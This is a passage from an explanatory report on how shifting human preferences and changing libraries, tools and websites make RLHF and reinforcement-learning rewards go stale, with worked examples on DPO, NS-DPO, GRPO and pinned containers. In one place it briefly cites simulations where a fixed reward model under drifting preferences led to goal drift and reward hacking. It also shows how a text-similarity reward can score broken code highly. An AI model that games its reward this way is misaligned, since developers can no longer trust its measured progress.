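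Evidence about the judges' condition comes from a related task, sentiment labelling. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), three annotators labelled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.98 on tweets they labelled within a minute of each other and 0.65 on tweets they labelled more than a day apart. Two annotators also showed a pattern consistent with labelling without much attention. It is unknown whether people comparing chatbot answers behave the same way.

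### A hypothesis about judges under strain

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that stressful working conditions could shift annotators' preferences in one direction. Annotators who read distressing material for weeks might begin to favour answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. They outline a plan for testing this hypothesis but do not measure such a shift.

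Its central argument is that collecting more labels would not remove the bias. Let $p_0$ be the share of judges who would normally prefer an answer. Suppose a fraction $f$ of the labels come from judges under strain, and strain raises their preference for that answer by $\delta$. The share in the dataset is then

$$\bar p = (1-f)\,p_0 + f\,(p_0+\delta) = p_0 + f\delta$$

With $f = 0.2$ and $\delta = 0.15$, an even split becomes 53% to 47%. The reward model learns a gap of about 0.12 between two answers that should score equally. With $\beta = 0.5$ and equal starting probabilities, the best policy then gives the comforting answer about 1.27 times as often as the other. The effect on one pair is small, but it could recur in every conversation about grief or loneliness.

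Judges who share an employer and a workload may also make similar errors. In one of the paper's illustrations, 1,000 judges are divided into groups of 200, and errors within each group have a correlation of 0.1. Together they provide about as much evidence as 48 independent judges. The correlation makes the average less certain but doesn't change the size of the bias.

All these values are illustrative. The evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation, where workers label violent or abusive material, and little is known about people who rank chatbot answers. An audit would check whether preferences change with time on the job or with recent exposure to distressing prompts. It would also look for sudden changes when a company revises its rubric, the written criteria raters follow. The hypothesis would lose support if labels stayed stable after accounting for the topic, the model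 version and rubric changes. The most direct test requires records of individual raters, which only the companies have. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also treat a revised rubric as a possible cause of drift, but they report no measured case.

### What happens when old and new labels are pooled

In the following example, half of all judges switch sides. None of these studies found a change that large, but it makes the mechanism easy to see.

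Suppose 80% of people preferred A, the answer with emoji, before a change in taste, and 30% prefer it afterwards. The dataset contains 900 labels from before the change and 100 from after it. A won 720 of the old comparisons and 30 of the new ones, which makes 750 out of 1,000, or 75%. The Bradley-Terry model has one reward for each answer at all times, so the best it can do is to match this pooled rate:

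$$\hat r_A - \hat r_B = \ln\frac{0.75}{0.25} = \ln 3 \approx 1.10$$

The gap that describes people's present preferences has the opposite sign:

$$r_A - r_B = \ln\frac{0.3}{0.7} \approx -0.85$$

Training then enlarges the error. If the reference policy gives A and B equally often, the best policy's odds of A over B are $e^{(r_A - r_B)/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.5$, this squares the odds in the data, so 3 to 1 becomes 9 to 1, and the model gives the emoji answer 90% of the time. If it had learned the present preferences, it would favour the plain paragraph by $(7/3)^2$, or about 5.4 to 1.

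Generating new responses does not help, because a reward model trained on the pooled labels gives A the same advantage of $\ln 3$.

A larger dataset doesn't help either if the proportions stay the same. With 90,000 old labels and 10,000 new ones, the pooled rate is still 75%, and the extra data only makes the wrong answer look more certain. If $s$ is the share of labels collected after the change, the pooled preference for A is $0.8 - 0.5s$, so A stays ahead until $s$ reaches 60%. With 900 old labels, a tie requires 1,350 new ones, which would take a developer who collects 100 a month more than a year.

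The counts alone don't show whether preferences changed, because a population that had always preferred A by three to one would produce the same 750 and 250. Telling a lasting disagreement from a change of mind requires the dates on the labels.

### Discounting old labels

If the dates are available, the best-developed offline remedy is to give older labels less weight. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, do this with non-stationary direct preference optimisation (NS-DPO), which they presented at the machine-learning conference ICML. They begin by letting the reward in the Bradley-Terry model depend on the time $t$ of the judgement:

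$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x, t) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1,t) - r(x,y_2,t)\big)$$

The labels come from times 1 to $T-1$, and the aim is a policy for the present, $T$. The derivation then follows that of ordinary DPO and gives the same loss with one extra factor:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NS}}(\theta) = -\sum_{i} \gamma^{\,T-t_i-1}\, \log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\rho_\theta(x_i,y_{w,i})}{\rho_\theta(x_i,y_{l,i})}\right)$$

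Here $i$ numbers the labels, and $\rho_\theta$ is again a response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference policy.

The discount $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. A label from the most recent period has a weight of 1, and the weight is multiplied by $\gamma$ for each earlier period. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the method becomes ordinary DPO. It takes no more compute than DPO because the weights only rescale the updates.

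NS-DPO fits a single, present-day reward to all the labels and uses the discount to limit the influence of outdated ones, without reconstructing how preferences developed. A sliding window is a simpler version of the same idea that gives full weight to labels from the last $w$ periods and ignores older ones.

### What the theory guarantees

No method can learn present preferences from past labels if preferences may change without limit. Son and colleagues therefore cap the total amount of change. They analyse policies that score a response by a weighted sum of $d$ fixed features, where $\theta^*_t$ is the list of weights for the best policy at time $t$. The cap, called the variation budget, is

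$$\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \big\lVert \theta^*_{t+1} - \theta^*_t \big\rVert_2 \;\le\; B_T$$

One sudden reversal or many small steps can use up the same budget. The theorem bounds the regret, which here means the expected reward of the best present policy minus that of the trained policy. For $n$ labels, and ignoring constants and logarithms,

$$\text{regret} \;\lesssim\; d\,B_T^{1/2}\,n^{-1/4} \qquad \text{with} \qquad \gamma = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{B_T}{dT}}$$

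Standard offline methods achieve a bound of $n^{-1/2}$ when the reward never changes. Halving that bound takes four times as many labels, compared with sixteen times as many under drift.

The slower rate follows from the discount. With a discount of $\gamma$, only about the last $1/(1-\gamma)$ periods carry much weight, and the theorem chooses $\gamma$ so that this number is proportional to $\sqrt{T}$. Because the number of labels grows with the number of periods, only about $\sqrt{n}$ of the $n$ labels have much influence. Statistical error usually falls with the square root of the number of useful labels, so here it falls as $n^{-1/4}$. This choice of $\gamma$ discounts old labels enough to limit the error from outdated preferences while keeping enough labels to limit statistical error.

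The recommended $\gamma$ depends on $B_T$, which the theorem assumes is known, but in practice developers rarely know how much preferences have changed. The bound improves with more data only if $B_T$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt{T}$. If preferences keep drifting at a steady rate, $B_T$ grows in proportion to $T$, and a longer history makes the bound worse.

The data must also include labels from every period, with the number per period between a fixed minimum and maximum. Otherwise, preferences could change during a gap in the labels, and the data would contain no evidence of the change. The responses in the dataset must also vary along every feature that the policy uses, so the coverage problem remains even when the discount accounts for the age of the labels.

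### Tests with simulated drift

Son and colleagues first tested NS-DPO on an artificial problem with eight features and 20 comparisons in each of 100 time steps. Preferences stayed fixed for 33 steps, rotated gradually for the next 33, then stayed fixed again. NS-DPO predicted more than 80% of current preferences correctly with any discount from 0.5 to 0.97. The theorem's formula gives a discount of about 0.94 for this problem. A sliding window reached similar accuracy but was more sensitive to its length. It worked best when it covered the last stable period. Training was slower when the window was much shorter, and accuracy fell when it included older, conflicting labels.

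They then trained Llama-2-7B-chat on three datasets, again with 100 time steps:

| Source of the prompts | Simulated change |
|---|---|
| GlobalOpinionQA (survey questions) | Opinions move gradually from those of the United States to those of Germany, Japan or Brazil |
| UltraFeedback (general instructions) | Labels switch from one reward model to another at step 51, 66 or 81 |
| Helpful-Harmless (Anthropic's dialogues) | Labels switch from a helpfulness score to a safety score, suddenly or gradually |

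On the survey questions, NS-DPO predicted over 60% of the final preferences correctly, compared with about 55% for DPO and IPO. Adding the time step to the prompt so that ordinary DPO could learn the trend made no meaningful difference. NS-DPO led by up to 20 points when preferences changed suddenly late in the data, and by more than 10 points when they changed gradually on Helpful-Harmless.

In the UltraFeedback tests, NS-DPO's accuracy stayed above 50% even when the preference change reversed every label, while plain DPO learned the old preferences. Much of this difference comes from NS-DPO's discount, $\gamma$, which gives older labels less weight. With $\gamma$ at 0.95 and a change at step 81, only 20% of the labels were up to date, but they carried about 65% of the total weight.

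On Helpful-Harmless, the team set the discount using the time of the change, which they knew because they had created the change. For a change at step 81, their formula gives a discount of about 0.76, which leaves the outdated labels with less than 1% of the weight. These results show how well discounting works when the time of the change is known, which is a much easier case than having to detect it.

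On UltraFeedback data without drift, NS-DPO matched DPO. Son and colleagues therefore recommend it even when nobody knows whether preferences have drifted. They also report that the methods do about equally well when a change affects 70% of the pairs or fewer. The largest benefits came when preferences changed far more than Chen and colleagues found in real pairwise votes.

All the drift in these tests is simulated, and none of them tracks a group of people who changed their minds. Moving from American to German opinion changes who answers, and replacing one reward model with another is closer to giving the judges new instructions.

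Accuracy here is also a narrow measure, since it covers only how often the policy's implied reward ranks unseen pairs correctly. Nobody judged the text the models wrote. NS-DPO, like DPO, compares only stored responses, so high accuracy does not rule out a runaway policy like the one in the news summary example.

### The price of discounting

The example with A and B shows how discounting old labels reduces precision. Suppose the 1,000 labels come from ten periods of 100 each and preferences changed just before the last period. If $S = \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots + \gamma^9$ is the combined weight of the nine old periods, the weighted share preferring A is $(0.3 + 0.8S)/(1+S)$. The statistical weight of the dataset is the number of equally weighted labels that would give the same precision, $(\sum w_i)^2 / \sum w_i^2$, where $w_i$ is the weight of label $i$.

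| Treatment of the labels | Weighted preference for A | Trained policy favours | Statistical weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| No discount | 75% | A by 9 to 1 | 1,000 |
| $\gamma = 0.5$ | 55% | A by 1.5 to 1 | 299 |
| $\gamma = 0.3$ | 45% | B by 1.5 to 1 | 186 |
| $\gamma = 0.1$ | 35% | B by 3.4 to 1 | 122 |
| Last period only | 30% | B by 5.4 to 1 | 100 |

If the weight halves with each period back in time, the nine old periods together still weigh about as much as the new one, and B does not rank first. B ranks first only if $\gamma$ is below about 0.4. At 0.3 the ranking is right, but the estimated preference for B is much too weak, and the effective sample size falls by more than four fifths. With so little effective data, chance would put A first in roughly one in fifteen such datasets.

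Keeping only the last period works best here because the change was sudden and every later label reflects the new preference, but it requires knowing when the change happened. Averaging the last two periods gives A 55% and ranks it first again.

A hundred labels are plenty for one pair of answers, but a real dataset spreads its labels over thousands of topics, and some may have few or no recent labels. If preferences on such a topic never changed, heavily discounting old labels throws away good evidence.

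NS-DPO matched DPO in the test on data without drift, even though its discount left 10,000 labels with the statistical weight of about 3,900. The discount was 0.95 for each of 100 steps, which is equivalent to about 0.6 for each tenth of the data. In the example, the same discount would give A a weighted preference of 60% and still rank the wrong answer first.

### What reweighting cannot repair

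Discounts and windows both require dates. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say that RLHF datasets often include timestamps, but Ghafouri and colleagues found that widely used ones lack the repeated judgements or time information needed to check whether preferences are stable. If one file combines several undated collections, their release dates give at best a rough order. Without any dates, no weighting scheme can pick out the 100 recent labels among the 1,000.

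Reweighting cannot correct for a change that happens after the last label, because it only averages the recorded preferences. If all ten periods came before the change, A has 80% support in each of them, and any discount or window returns 80%. With $\beta = 0.5$, the trained policy favours A by 16 to 1. People now prefer B, but developers can find that out only by collecting new judgements.

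## What happens when the code libraries, tools and websites behind a reward change?

Changes in software are easier to detect than changes in people's preferences, because a program can run an answer and check whether it works. But this check can detect a change only if it runs the answer on the software people have now.

### Rewards that come from running something

Some tasks have results that a program can check, so training can do without human judges and a reward model. For code, the program runs unit tests, which are short checks such as whether a multiplication function returns 6 for 2 and 3. For tool calls, the model writes a request to another piece of software, such as a flight search, and the program checks whether the request went through and led to the right answer. For web tasks, the model clicks and types in a browser, and then a script or a second model inspects the final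 page. The reward is usually 1 for success and 0 for failure:

$$R(x,y,e) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } y \text{ passes the checks for } x \text{ in environment } e \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The reward depends on the environment $e$, which includes the installed library versions and any websites or services that the answer uses. The usual notation, $R(x,y)$, omits $e$, much as the Bradley-Terry model omits time. When $e$ changes, the same answer to the same prompt can receive a different reward. If the flight-search company renames a field from `date` to `departure_date`, a request that received a reward of 1 last month receives 0 today.

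### A stored winner that no longer runs

pandas is a Python library for working with tables. Suppose a prompt asks for code that adds the rows of one table, `new`, to the end of another, `sales`. A dataset from the time of pandas 1.3 contains two answers:

- A: `sales = sales.append(new)`
- B: `sales = pd.concat([sales, new])`

Both answers worked, and the judge preferred A because it is shorter. Then pandas 1.4 deprecated `DataFrame.append`, meaning its developers told users to stop using it, and pandas 2.0 removed it, so answer A now stops with an error. Answer B works in both the old and the new version.

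The DPO loss depends only on how likely the policy and the reference policy are to give A and B, so the removal does not affect it. With $\beta = 0.5$, the loss on this pair starts at $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, and falls to 0.31 once training has raised the odds of A against B by a factor of $e^2$, or about 7.4. While the loss falls, the share of answers that work drops from 50% to 12%, assuming the reference policy gave only these two answers, and gave them equally often.

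Discounting old labels, as NS-DPO does, would weaken the push towards A, but also the equally old labels for functions that still work.

### The same code in old and current versions

Now suppose the policy writes eight new answers to this prompt, five with `append` and three with `concat`. GRPO usually also divides each reward's difference from the group's average by the group's standard deviation, which gives a standardised advantage. What the policy learns depends on how the developer gets the feedback:

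| Treatment | What runs | `append` | `concat` | Effect on the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse the stored result | Nothing | Recorded winner | Recorded loser | Towards `append` |
| Test new answers with pandas 1.3 | All eight answers | Passes, advantage 0 | Passes, advantage 0 | None |
| Test new answers with current pandas | All eight answers | Fails, advantage −0.77 | Passes, advantage +1.29 | Towards `concat` |

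Reusing the stored result means training on the recorded pair with DPO, as above. No code runs, so nothing can reveal the error.

In the second treatment, the developer tests the new answers in a container, a packaged copy of an operating system and its software. The container is pinned, meaning that its library versions are fixed, so the code still runs on pandas 1.3. All eight answers pass, so every reward equals the average and the policy doesn't change. If the reward also includes a small bonus for short code, the `append` answers again score higher than the others.

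Only the tests run with current pandas detect that `append` was removed. Three of the eight answers pass, so the average reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.48. The update makes `concat` more likely and `append` less likely, although nobody told the model that pandas had changed.

Rerunning the two stored answers with current pandas would also reverse the preference between them, without any online sampling. This works here because the dataset contains B. If both stored answers used `append`, both would fail, and the pair would provide no evidence about the replacement.

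Online training has a similar limit, because running the code shows that an answer has stopped working, but the model still has to generate one that works. If all eight new answers use `append`, they all fail, every advantage is zero, and the policy doesn't change. A policy that uses `concat` in 5% of its answers will use it at least once in about 34% of groups of eight, and one that uses it in 1% will do so in about 8%. For a function added after the model's original training, the chance may be close to zero.

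### Why developers pin old versions

Developers often choose pinned containers so that the same answer always gets the same reward. A rise in the average reward during training then means that the policy has improved on those tests. On live websites, the average may instead change because the sites have become easier or harder.

Pinning also makes separate runs comparable. *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026) reports that companies changed WebVoyager, a set of tasks on live websites, in different ways after its creators stopped maintaining it. One company excluded 55 tasks as impossible, although many were only difficult. Another made tasks easier, for example by asking for a recipe with at least 4.5 stars instead of five, so the two companies' success rates no longer measure the same thing. *RMSWeb* (2026), which trains web agents with reinforcement learning, handles live sites more carefully.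 It moves expired travel dates into the future and runs all its own model evaluations within the same period.

The third reason is that many users are on old versions. In *Beyond Repository Boundaries*, Le-Anh, Hai and colleagues (2026) ran 316 coding tasks with older and newer versions of 13 libraries. Given only the task, Kimi-K2.5 solved 31.5% on its first attempt with the older versions and 41.4% with the newer ones. Rewarding a model only for code that works with the latest release could widen that gap.

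In the pandas example, a developer could test each answer in both versions and reward only those that pass in both, which favours `concat`. This doesn't work for functions that exist in only one version. A more general solution is to name the version in the prompt and run the tests in that version, so users with different versions can get different answers that are both correct. Even without training, naming the version raised Kimi-K2.5's results to 35.3% with the older versions and 44.3% with the newer ones. The developer still has to add a container for each new release, or training will become outdated again.

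### Containers also age

A common way to pin an environment is to allow internet access while building the container and then cut it off. The instructions in *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) require everything the tests need to be in place before the network is cut off. The tests then cannot download a newer library by accident, but they also cannot detect that one exists.

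Building such a container for old code is difficult. If a project's files don't list exact versions of its dependencies, the installer fetches the latest ones, which may not work with the old code. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) calls this "dependency version drift". *Kimi-Dev* (2025), which trained a coding model with reinforcement learning, chose a Python version by the year of each code change and installed fixed dependencies. For one dataset, it built working environments for 3,846 of about 6,380 tasks, or 60%. The tasks that drop out may not be a random sample, because old projects with many dependencies are probably harder to rebuild.

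A finished container can keep working for years even if its Dockerfile, the recipe for building it, no longer works. *Taming the Drift* (2026) classified 1,040 causes of such failures. Application dependencies and build steps accounted for 65.4%, and the system and runtime environment for another 15.1%. A team that keeps its finished containers can avoid many of these problems until it needs to change and rebuild them.

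### How far models lag behind libraries

Models learn most of what they know about libraries from old code. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Meet Library Evolution*, carried out the first study of how often models complete code with deprecated calls. In one of their examples, PyTorch replaced its least-squares function `torch.gels` with `torch.lstsq` in 2019, then replaced that with `torch.linalg.lstsq` in 2021. The researchers gave seven models 28,125 unfinished pieces of code involving 145 such replacements, and all seven had trouble with deprecated calls.

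*When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate of deprecated calls of 25% to 38% in that earlier study. It also cites VersiCode, a 2024 benchmark that tests whether models can write code for a particular library version, as evidence that models often fail to do so.

In *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to solve 1,000 programming problems from the website Stack Overflow and name the library versions that their code needed. The models mostly named a small range of popular releases that came out 9 to 31 months before their training data ended, even though that data could have included later versions. A more recent training cutoff therefore doesn't fully remove the models' lag behind current releases.

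The library versions that the models chose often failed in practice. When the models wrote the version next to each import, between 19.7% and 63.2% of the answers passed a check that the libraries would install and match the code. Further tests showed that the versions, not the quality of the code, caused the installation failures. Setting the versions from outside helped substantially, but telling the models to choose safe versions did not.

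Ashik and colleagues tested how models handle library changes described in their prompts. They collected 270 changes to Python libraries from releases after December 2023: 45 deprecated or removed functions, 128 modified ones and 97 new ones. The 11 models had earlier training cutoffs, so the results don't show how far today's models lag. Each model received a short description of the change and had to write an example that used the updated function. The team then ran the example in the library version that introduced the change.

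| Information in the prompt | Answers that adopted the change | Of those, answers that ran |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the change | 74.6% | 42.6% |
| Description and full documentation | 92.9% | 66.4% |

The second percentage counts only answers that adopted the change. Of all answers, roughly a third both adopted the change and ran when the model had only the description, and about 60% did so with the documentation. Asking the models to reason first and then check their own code increased the share that ran, among answers that adopted the change, from 66% to about 74%.

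Modified functions were the hardest. With full documentation, only 58% of the answers that adopted the change ran. Ashik and colleagues suggest that a familiar function with slightly different parameters conflicts more with what the model learned than a new function does. Wrong parameters were also a common reason that answers still failed to run.

### Old calls often keep working for a while

He and Xiao (2026), in *Evolution of Deprecated APIs and Their Replacements in Python Libraries*, followed 830 deprecated classes, functions and methods in 33 libraries. For each one, they prepared a working call and ran it in successive releases until it failed or they reached August 2025.

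In 68.6% of cases, the old call still worked in the release that announced the deprecation; in the rest, it had already stopped working. In 147 cases, the developers removed the original definition but the old call kept working, usually because the old name now pointed to other code.

During training, current tests can detect a change later than the release notes announce it. Code that called `DataFrame.append` still ran in pandas 1.4 and 1.5, although it printed a warning, so a reward that only counts passed tests would have treated it as correct until version 2.0. Developers can get an earlier signal by lowering the reward each time the code triggers a deprecation warning.

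Many replacements are simple. He and Xiao found no change in parameters for 59% of functions and 71% of methods, so a developer could repair some stored answers by changing a name. `DataFrame.append` is harder to replace because its replacement is a separate function that takes a list of tables. Their dataset excludes this case because it covers only replacements of the same kind, such as one method for another.

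### Training a model to use release notes

Putting current documentation in the prompt takes little effort, and a developer can update it on the day of a release, but models sometimes follow what they learned in training instead. *ReCode* (Wu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to make models rely more on the documentation.

The team collected real changes from the release notes of libraries such as NumPy, pandas and PyTorch. For each change, GPT-4 wrote two versions of a short program, one with the old function and one with the new, and experts checked them. This produced about 2,000 examples. During training, the model received the old program and a description of the change, and had to write the updated program. They trained it with GRPO and with DAPO, a modified version of GRPO, sampling eight answers at a time.

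ReCode's training does not run the programs. An answer gets 1 point for following the required format and loses 1 for breaking it. It then gets a second score, which depends on whether its syntax is valid and how closely its text matches the stored target program:

$$R_{\text{code}} = \begin{cases} -2 & \text{if the syntax is invalid} \\ 3.5 \times \text{similarity} - 1.5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

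The similarity lies between 0 and 1, so a perfect match earns 2. This reward can favour code that doesn't work. If the target is `sales = pd.concat([sales, new])` and the model leaves out the square brackets, pandas raises an error. But only two of the target's 31 characters are missing, so counting them as edits gives a similarity of about 0.94 and a score of about 1.8. Wu and colleagues chose text similarity because they wanted to train the model to update old code, not to improve its general programming ability.

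The team tested the models on CodeUpdateArena, a set of 670 programming tasks based on library changes that another language model had invented, so the tested models could not have seen them before. This time the team ran the answers. Every model had the documentation in its prompt, so the untrained models' results show the effect of the documentation alone. HumanEval+ measures general coding ability. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to copy the target programs.

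| Model | Training | CodeUpdateArena | HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | None | 67.3% | 84.1% |
| | Supervised fine-tuning | 69.4% | 70.2% |
| | ReCode with GRPO | 74.6% | 82.3% |
| | ReCode with DAPO | 78.7% | 81.7% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-7B | None | 59.1% | 71.3% |
| | Supervised fine-tuning | 53.4% | 64.0% |
| | ReCode with GRPO | 63.6% | 67.7% |
| | ReCode with DAPO | 63.6% | 68.9% |
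| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | None | 75.7% | – |

ReCode improved both smaller models and harmed their general ability much less than supervised fine-tuning did. But the larger Qwen model, given documentation and no extra training, did better than the smaller Qwen model trained with GRPO and only 3 points worse than the same smaller model trained with DAPO. For a developer who can afford a larger model, documentation may be enough.

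ReCode uses new responses with old feedback, because the target programs stay fixed. It teaches a general skill that the model can apply to later changes without retraining. But the model cannot discover a change itself, so someone has to notice, for example, that pandas has removed `append` and put that information in the prompt. The tests also used invented changes with matching documentation, whereas a real developer may retrieve the wrong page or an outdated one.

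Retrieved documentation does not always help, as experiments by Le-Anh and colleagues show. With the older libraries, it raised Kimi-K2.5's result from 31.5% to 35.6%, barely more than naming the version did. With the newer libraries, it lowered the result from 41.4% to 40.4%. Giving the model relevant parts of the installed library's source code worked better, raising the result to 37.7% with the older libraries and 46.3% with the newer ones. The source code is guaranteed to match the installed version and is available even when nobody has written good documentation.

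Checking answers before the user receives them is another option that needs no training. In *Understanding and Mitigating Library-Related Issues in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), 84 of 100 generated Python files contained library errors, including missing packages, wrong imports and outdated functions. A system that compared the code with current libraries removed up to 54.6% of these errors. The check has to run every time the model writes code, whereas training could make the model less likely to produce these errors.

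### Websites that change during training

Websites can change faster than code libraries, and they rarely publish release notes. *DigiRL* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) tested how such changes affect a model that operates Android phones by looking at screenshots and tapping, swiping or typing. Its tasks included searching for a product on a shopping site and selecting the first result. Another AI model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, judged from the screen whether the phone-operating model had succeeded, and disagreed with human judges 2.8% of the time.

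The team first trained the model on attempts from 1 to 3 June. It then compared a frozen copy with one that kept training on its new attempts, using live shopping tasks from 7 to 11 June. The frozen copy gradually got worse, while the other maintained its performance.

The frozen copy's decline is evidence that the sites or apps had changed, because the model had not. The other copy's success is harder to interpret because it had both fresher data and more training, which might have helped even if every website had stayed the same. A third copy that kept training on the attempts from early June would have separated the two effects. The test also covered only five days and one set of tasks, so it cannot show how quickly web agents usually go out of date.

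*TimeWarp* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) avoided the unpredictability of live sites by building six versions of three websites, with designs from different periods of the web. The content and the 231 goals stayed the same, so any difference in success came from the design. Models that read a page's text became brittle after training on one version.

Training on successful attempts from several versions raised the success rate of Qwen-3 4B from 20.4% to 37.7%, and that of Llama-3.1 8B from 0.7% to 27.0%. The training data also included a stronger model's plans and reasoning, so the variety of designs does not explain the whole gain. The models were trained by imitation, not reinforcement learning, but the results suggest that a fixed dataset with enough variety can prepare a model for some changes, though no collection of past designs can prepare it for a shop that closes or removes a feature.

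Such changes add up over longer periods. *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025) found that 47% of the web tasks it checked for a new benchmark were either impossible to complete or had outdated reference solutions. A model trained on an offline dataset with tasks like these would learn to copy clicks that no longer work.

### When a correct answer fails

Current environments are also less reliable. Bai and colleagues mention pop-up advertisements, login requests, partly loaded pages, and sites that temporarily block access. Any of these can make a correct attempt fail, and GRPO treats that failure the same as a real mistake.

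Suppose all eight answers in a group are correct. They should all earn 1, which would leave the policy unchanged. But a server goes down during one of the tests, so that answer earns 0. The average reward is now 0.875 and the standard deviation about 0.33. The unlucky answer gets an advantage of

$$\frac{0 - 0.875}{0.331} \approx -2.65$$

and each of the others gets about $+0.38$. The update pushes strongly against a correct answer. In general, a single failure in a group of $n$ gets $-\sqrt{n-1}$, so in a group of 16 it would get about $-3.9$.

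If 2% of correct answers fail by accident, about 15% of groups of eight correct answers will contain at least one such failure. When accidents are equally likely for every answer, their effects cancel out on average, although training becomes noisier. They do more harm when they affect some kinds of answer more than others. Suppose each web page has a 2% chance of not loading. An agent that compares ten products on ten pages fails by accident 18% of the time, while one that looks at only two pages fails 4% of the time. Training would favour the less thorough search, even if both agents would otherwise find the right product.

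The simplest safeguard is to rerun failed tests. If the rerun is as likely to fail by accident as the first run, and independent of it, only 0.3% of the groups still contain a false failure. But an immediate rerun doesn't help when a server is down for an hour. Reruns also give wrong answers a second chance to pass by luck, which raises a 10% chance of passing to 19%.

It also helps to separate failures of the environment from failures of the answer. If a test ends in a lost connection, a developer can leave out that answer instead of giving it a reward of 0. In the example, the seven remaining answers all have a reward of 1, so the false update disappears. Developers need to apply this rule carefully, because a badly written program can also cause a timeout.

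DigiRL reduces the problem by estimating how much each action improved the chance of success, then training the model to repeat only the actions that score above a threshold. If a success is wrongly marked as a failure, DigiRL can miss a good example, but it doesn't directly push the model away from the action as GRPO would.

Health checks look for problems in the environment itself. *BeyondSWE* (2026), a coding benchmark, ran each task's tests five times and discarded tasks with inconsistent results. For most types of task, it also checked that the relevant tests failed before a known solution was applied and passed afterward. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026), a web research benchmark, commits its developers to checking 23 web addresses and 20 tasks by hand at regular intervals. They keep every earlier version so that old results remain interpretable. During training, a developer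 can run a known correct answer before each batch and pause training if it fails.

A health check can also hide the change that live testing is meant to detect. If the known correct solution for the pandas task uses `append`, it fails as soon as the container has pandas 2.0. A system that automatically discards tasks whose known solutions fail would remove this one, and the policy would get no signal to stop using `append`. Unlike a lost connection, which is usually temporary, this error returns on every run. If a solution using `concat` passes, the developer should keep the task and replace the outdated solution.

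## How closely can online training follow a change?

Preferences have no automatic test like the ones for code. Developers have to ask people which answer they prefer, or watch what users do with the answers, and then collect enough feedback to tell a change in preferences from random variation.

### New answers, old judge

Online training against a fixed reward model adapts to changes in the policy but not to changes in people's preferences. In the earlier example about sleep advice, a reward model trained before tastes changed still scores A, the answer with emoji, above B, the plain paragraph, although 70% of people now prefer B. If the policy writes eight new answers today, four of each kind, every A scores above the group's average and every B below it, so GRPO makes A more likely. Training moves the policy towards the same 16-to-1 preference for A that the old labels produce offline,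 and sampling more answers only makes that outcome more reliable.

Suppose two training runs use the same prompts, starting model, random numbers and reward model, but people's tastes changed last month in only one of them. People influence the updates only through the reward model, so both runs produce the same policy. The average reward also rises equally in both, so the training curve does not show that tastes changed.

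Prompts from live users are a partial exception because they can reflect current tastes, as when a user asks for advice "without emoji". But the old reward model still scores the reply.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) cites simulations by Carroll and colleagues in which preferences shifted while the reward model stayed fixed. The results included goal drift and reward hacking, where a system raises its measured reward through behaviour the reward was not meant to favour.

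Iterative DPO has the same limit if no one retrains its reward model. Each round can add thousands of newly judged responses, as *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) describes, but their labels will still reflect the old preferences.

### What developers have to renew

Users see a model follow a change in taste only after its developers collect new comparisons, retrain the reward model, retrain the policy and release the updated model.

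The comparisons have to come from the current population and cover answers like those the policy now produces. The old labels then need a low enough weight in reward model training, because in a pooled dataset they can outweigh the new ones for months.

The choice of reference policy is a less obvious problem when retraining the policy. Suppose the deployed model gives A 16 times as often as B, and the reward model has just learned the current 70% preference for B. With $\beta = 0.5$, the best new policy multiplies the reference policy's odds of A against B by $(3/7)^2$, or about 0.18. If the reference is the original model, which gives A and B equally often, the new policy favours B by about 5.4 to 1. If the reference is the deployed model, the new policy still favours A, by $16 \times 0.18$, or about 2.9 to 1.

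A second round that uses the newest policy as its reference gives odds of 1.9 to 1 for B, and a third gives about 10 to 1. The KL penalty therefore slows the correction when the reference policy already reflects the old preference. Replacing the reference every round eventually overcomes this, but then no fixed reference keeps the policy from drifting further and further.

If the feedback comes from users, developers can't learn how people react to a new policy's answers until they deploy the policy.

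### Noise against delay

Suppose a developer collects 100 labels a day on one pair of answers, and the share of people who prefer A moves by one percentage point a day. The developer estimates the current share by averaging the last $W$ days. The labels in that window are $W/2$ days old on average, so the estimate lags behind by half a point for every day in the window. A shorter window lags less but contains fewer labels, which makes it noisier. Near an even split, the standard error is 0.5 divided by the square root of the number of labels, so the total error is roughly

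$$\text{error}(W) \approx \frac{0.01\,W}{2} + \frac{0.5}{\sqrt{100\,W}}$$

| Window | Lag | Standard error | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.5 points | 5.0 points | 5.5 points |
| 3 days | 1.5 points | 2.9 points | 4.4 points |
| 7 days | 3.5 points | 1.9 points | 5.4 points |
| 30 days | 15.0 points | 0.9 points | 15.9 points |

The sum is lowest with a window of about three days. For a drift of $v$ per day and $n$ labels per day, its minimum is about $0.94\,(v/n)^{1/3}$, so halving the error takes eight times as many labels. With 800 labels a day, the best window is a day and a half, and the error is about 2.2 points.

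Training, testing and releasing the model also take time. A delay of $D$ days adds $0.01D$ to the error, regardless of the window. A week between the last label and the release raises the total error from 4.4 to 11.4 points. Eight times as many labels would then reduce it only to 9.2 points, so a developer with a slow pipeline gains more from speeding it up than from hiring more labellers.

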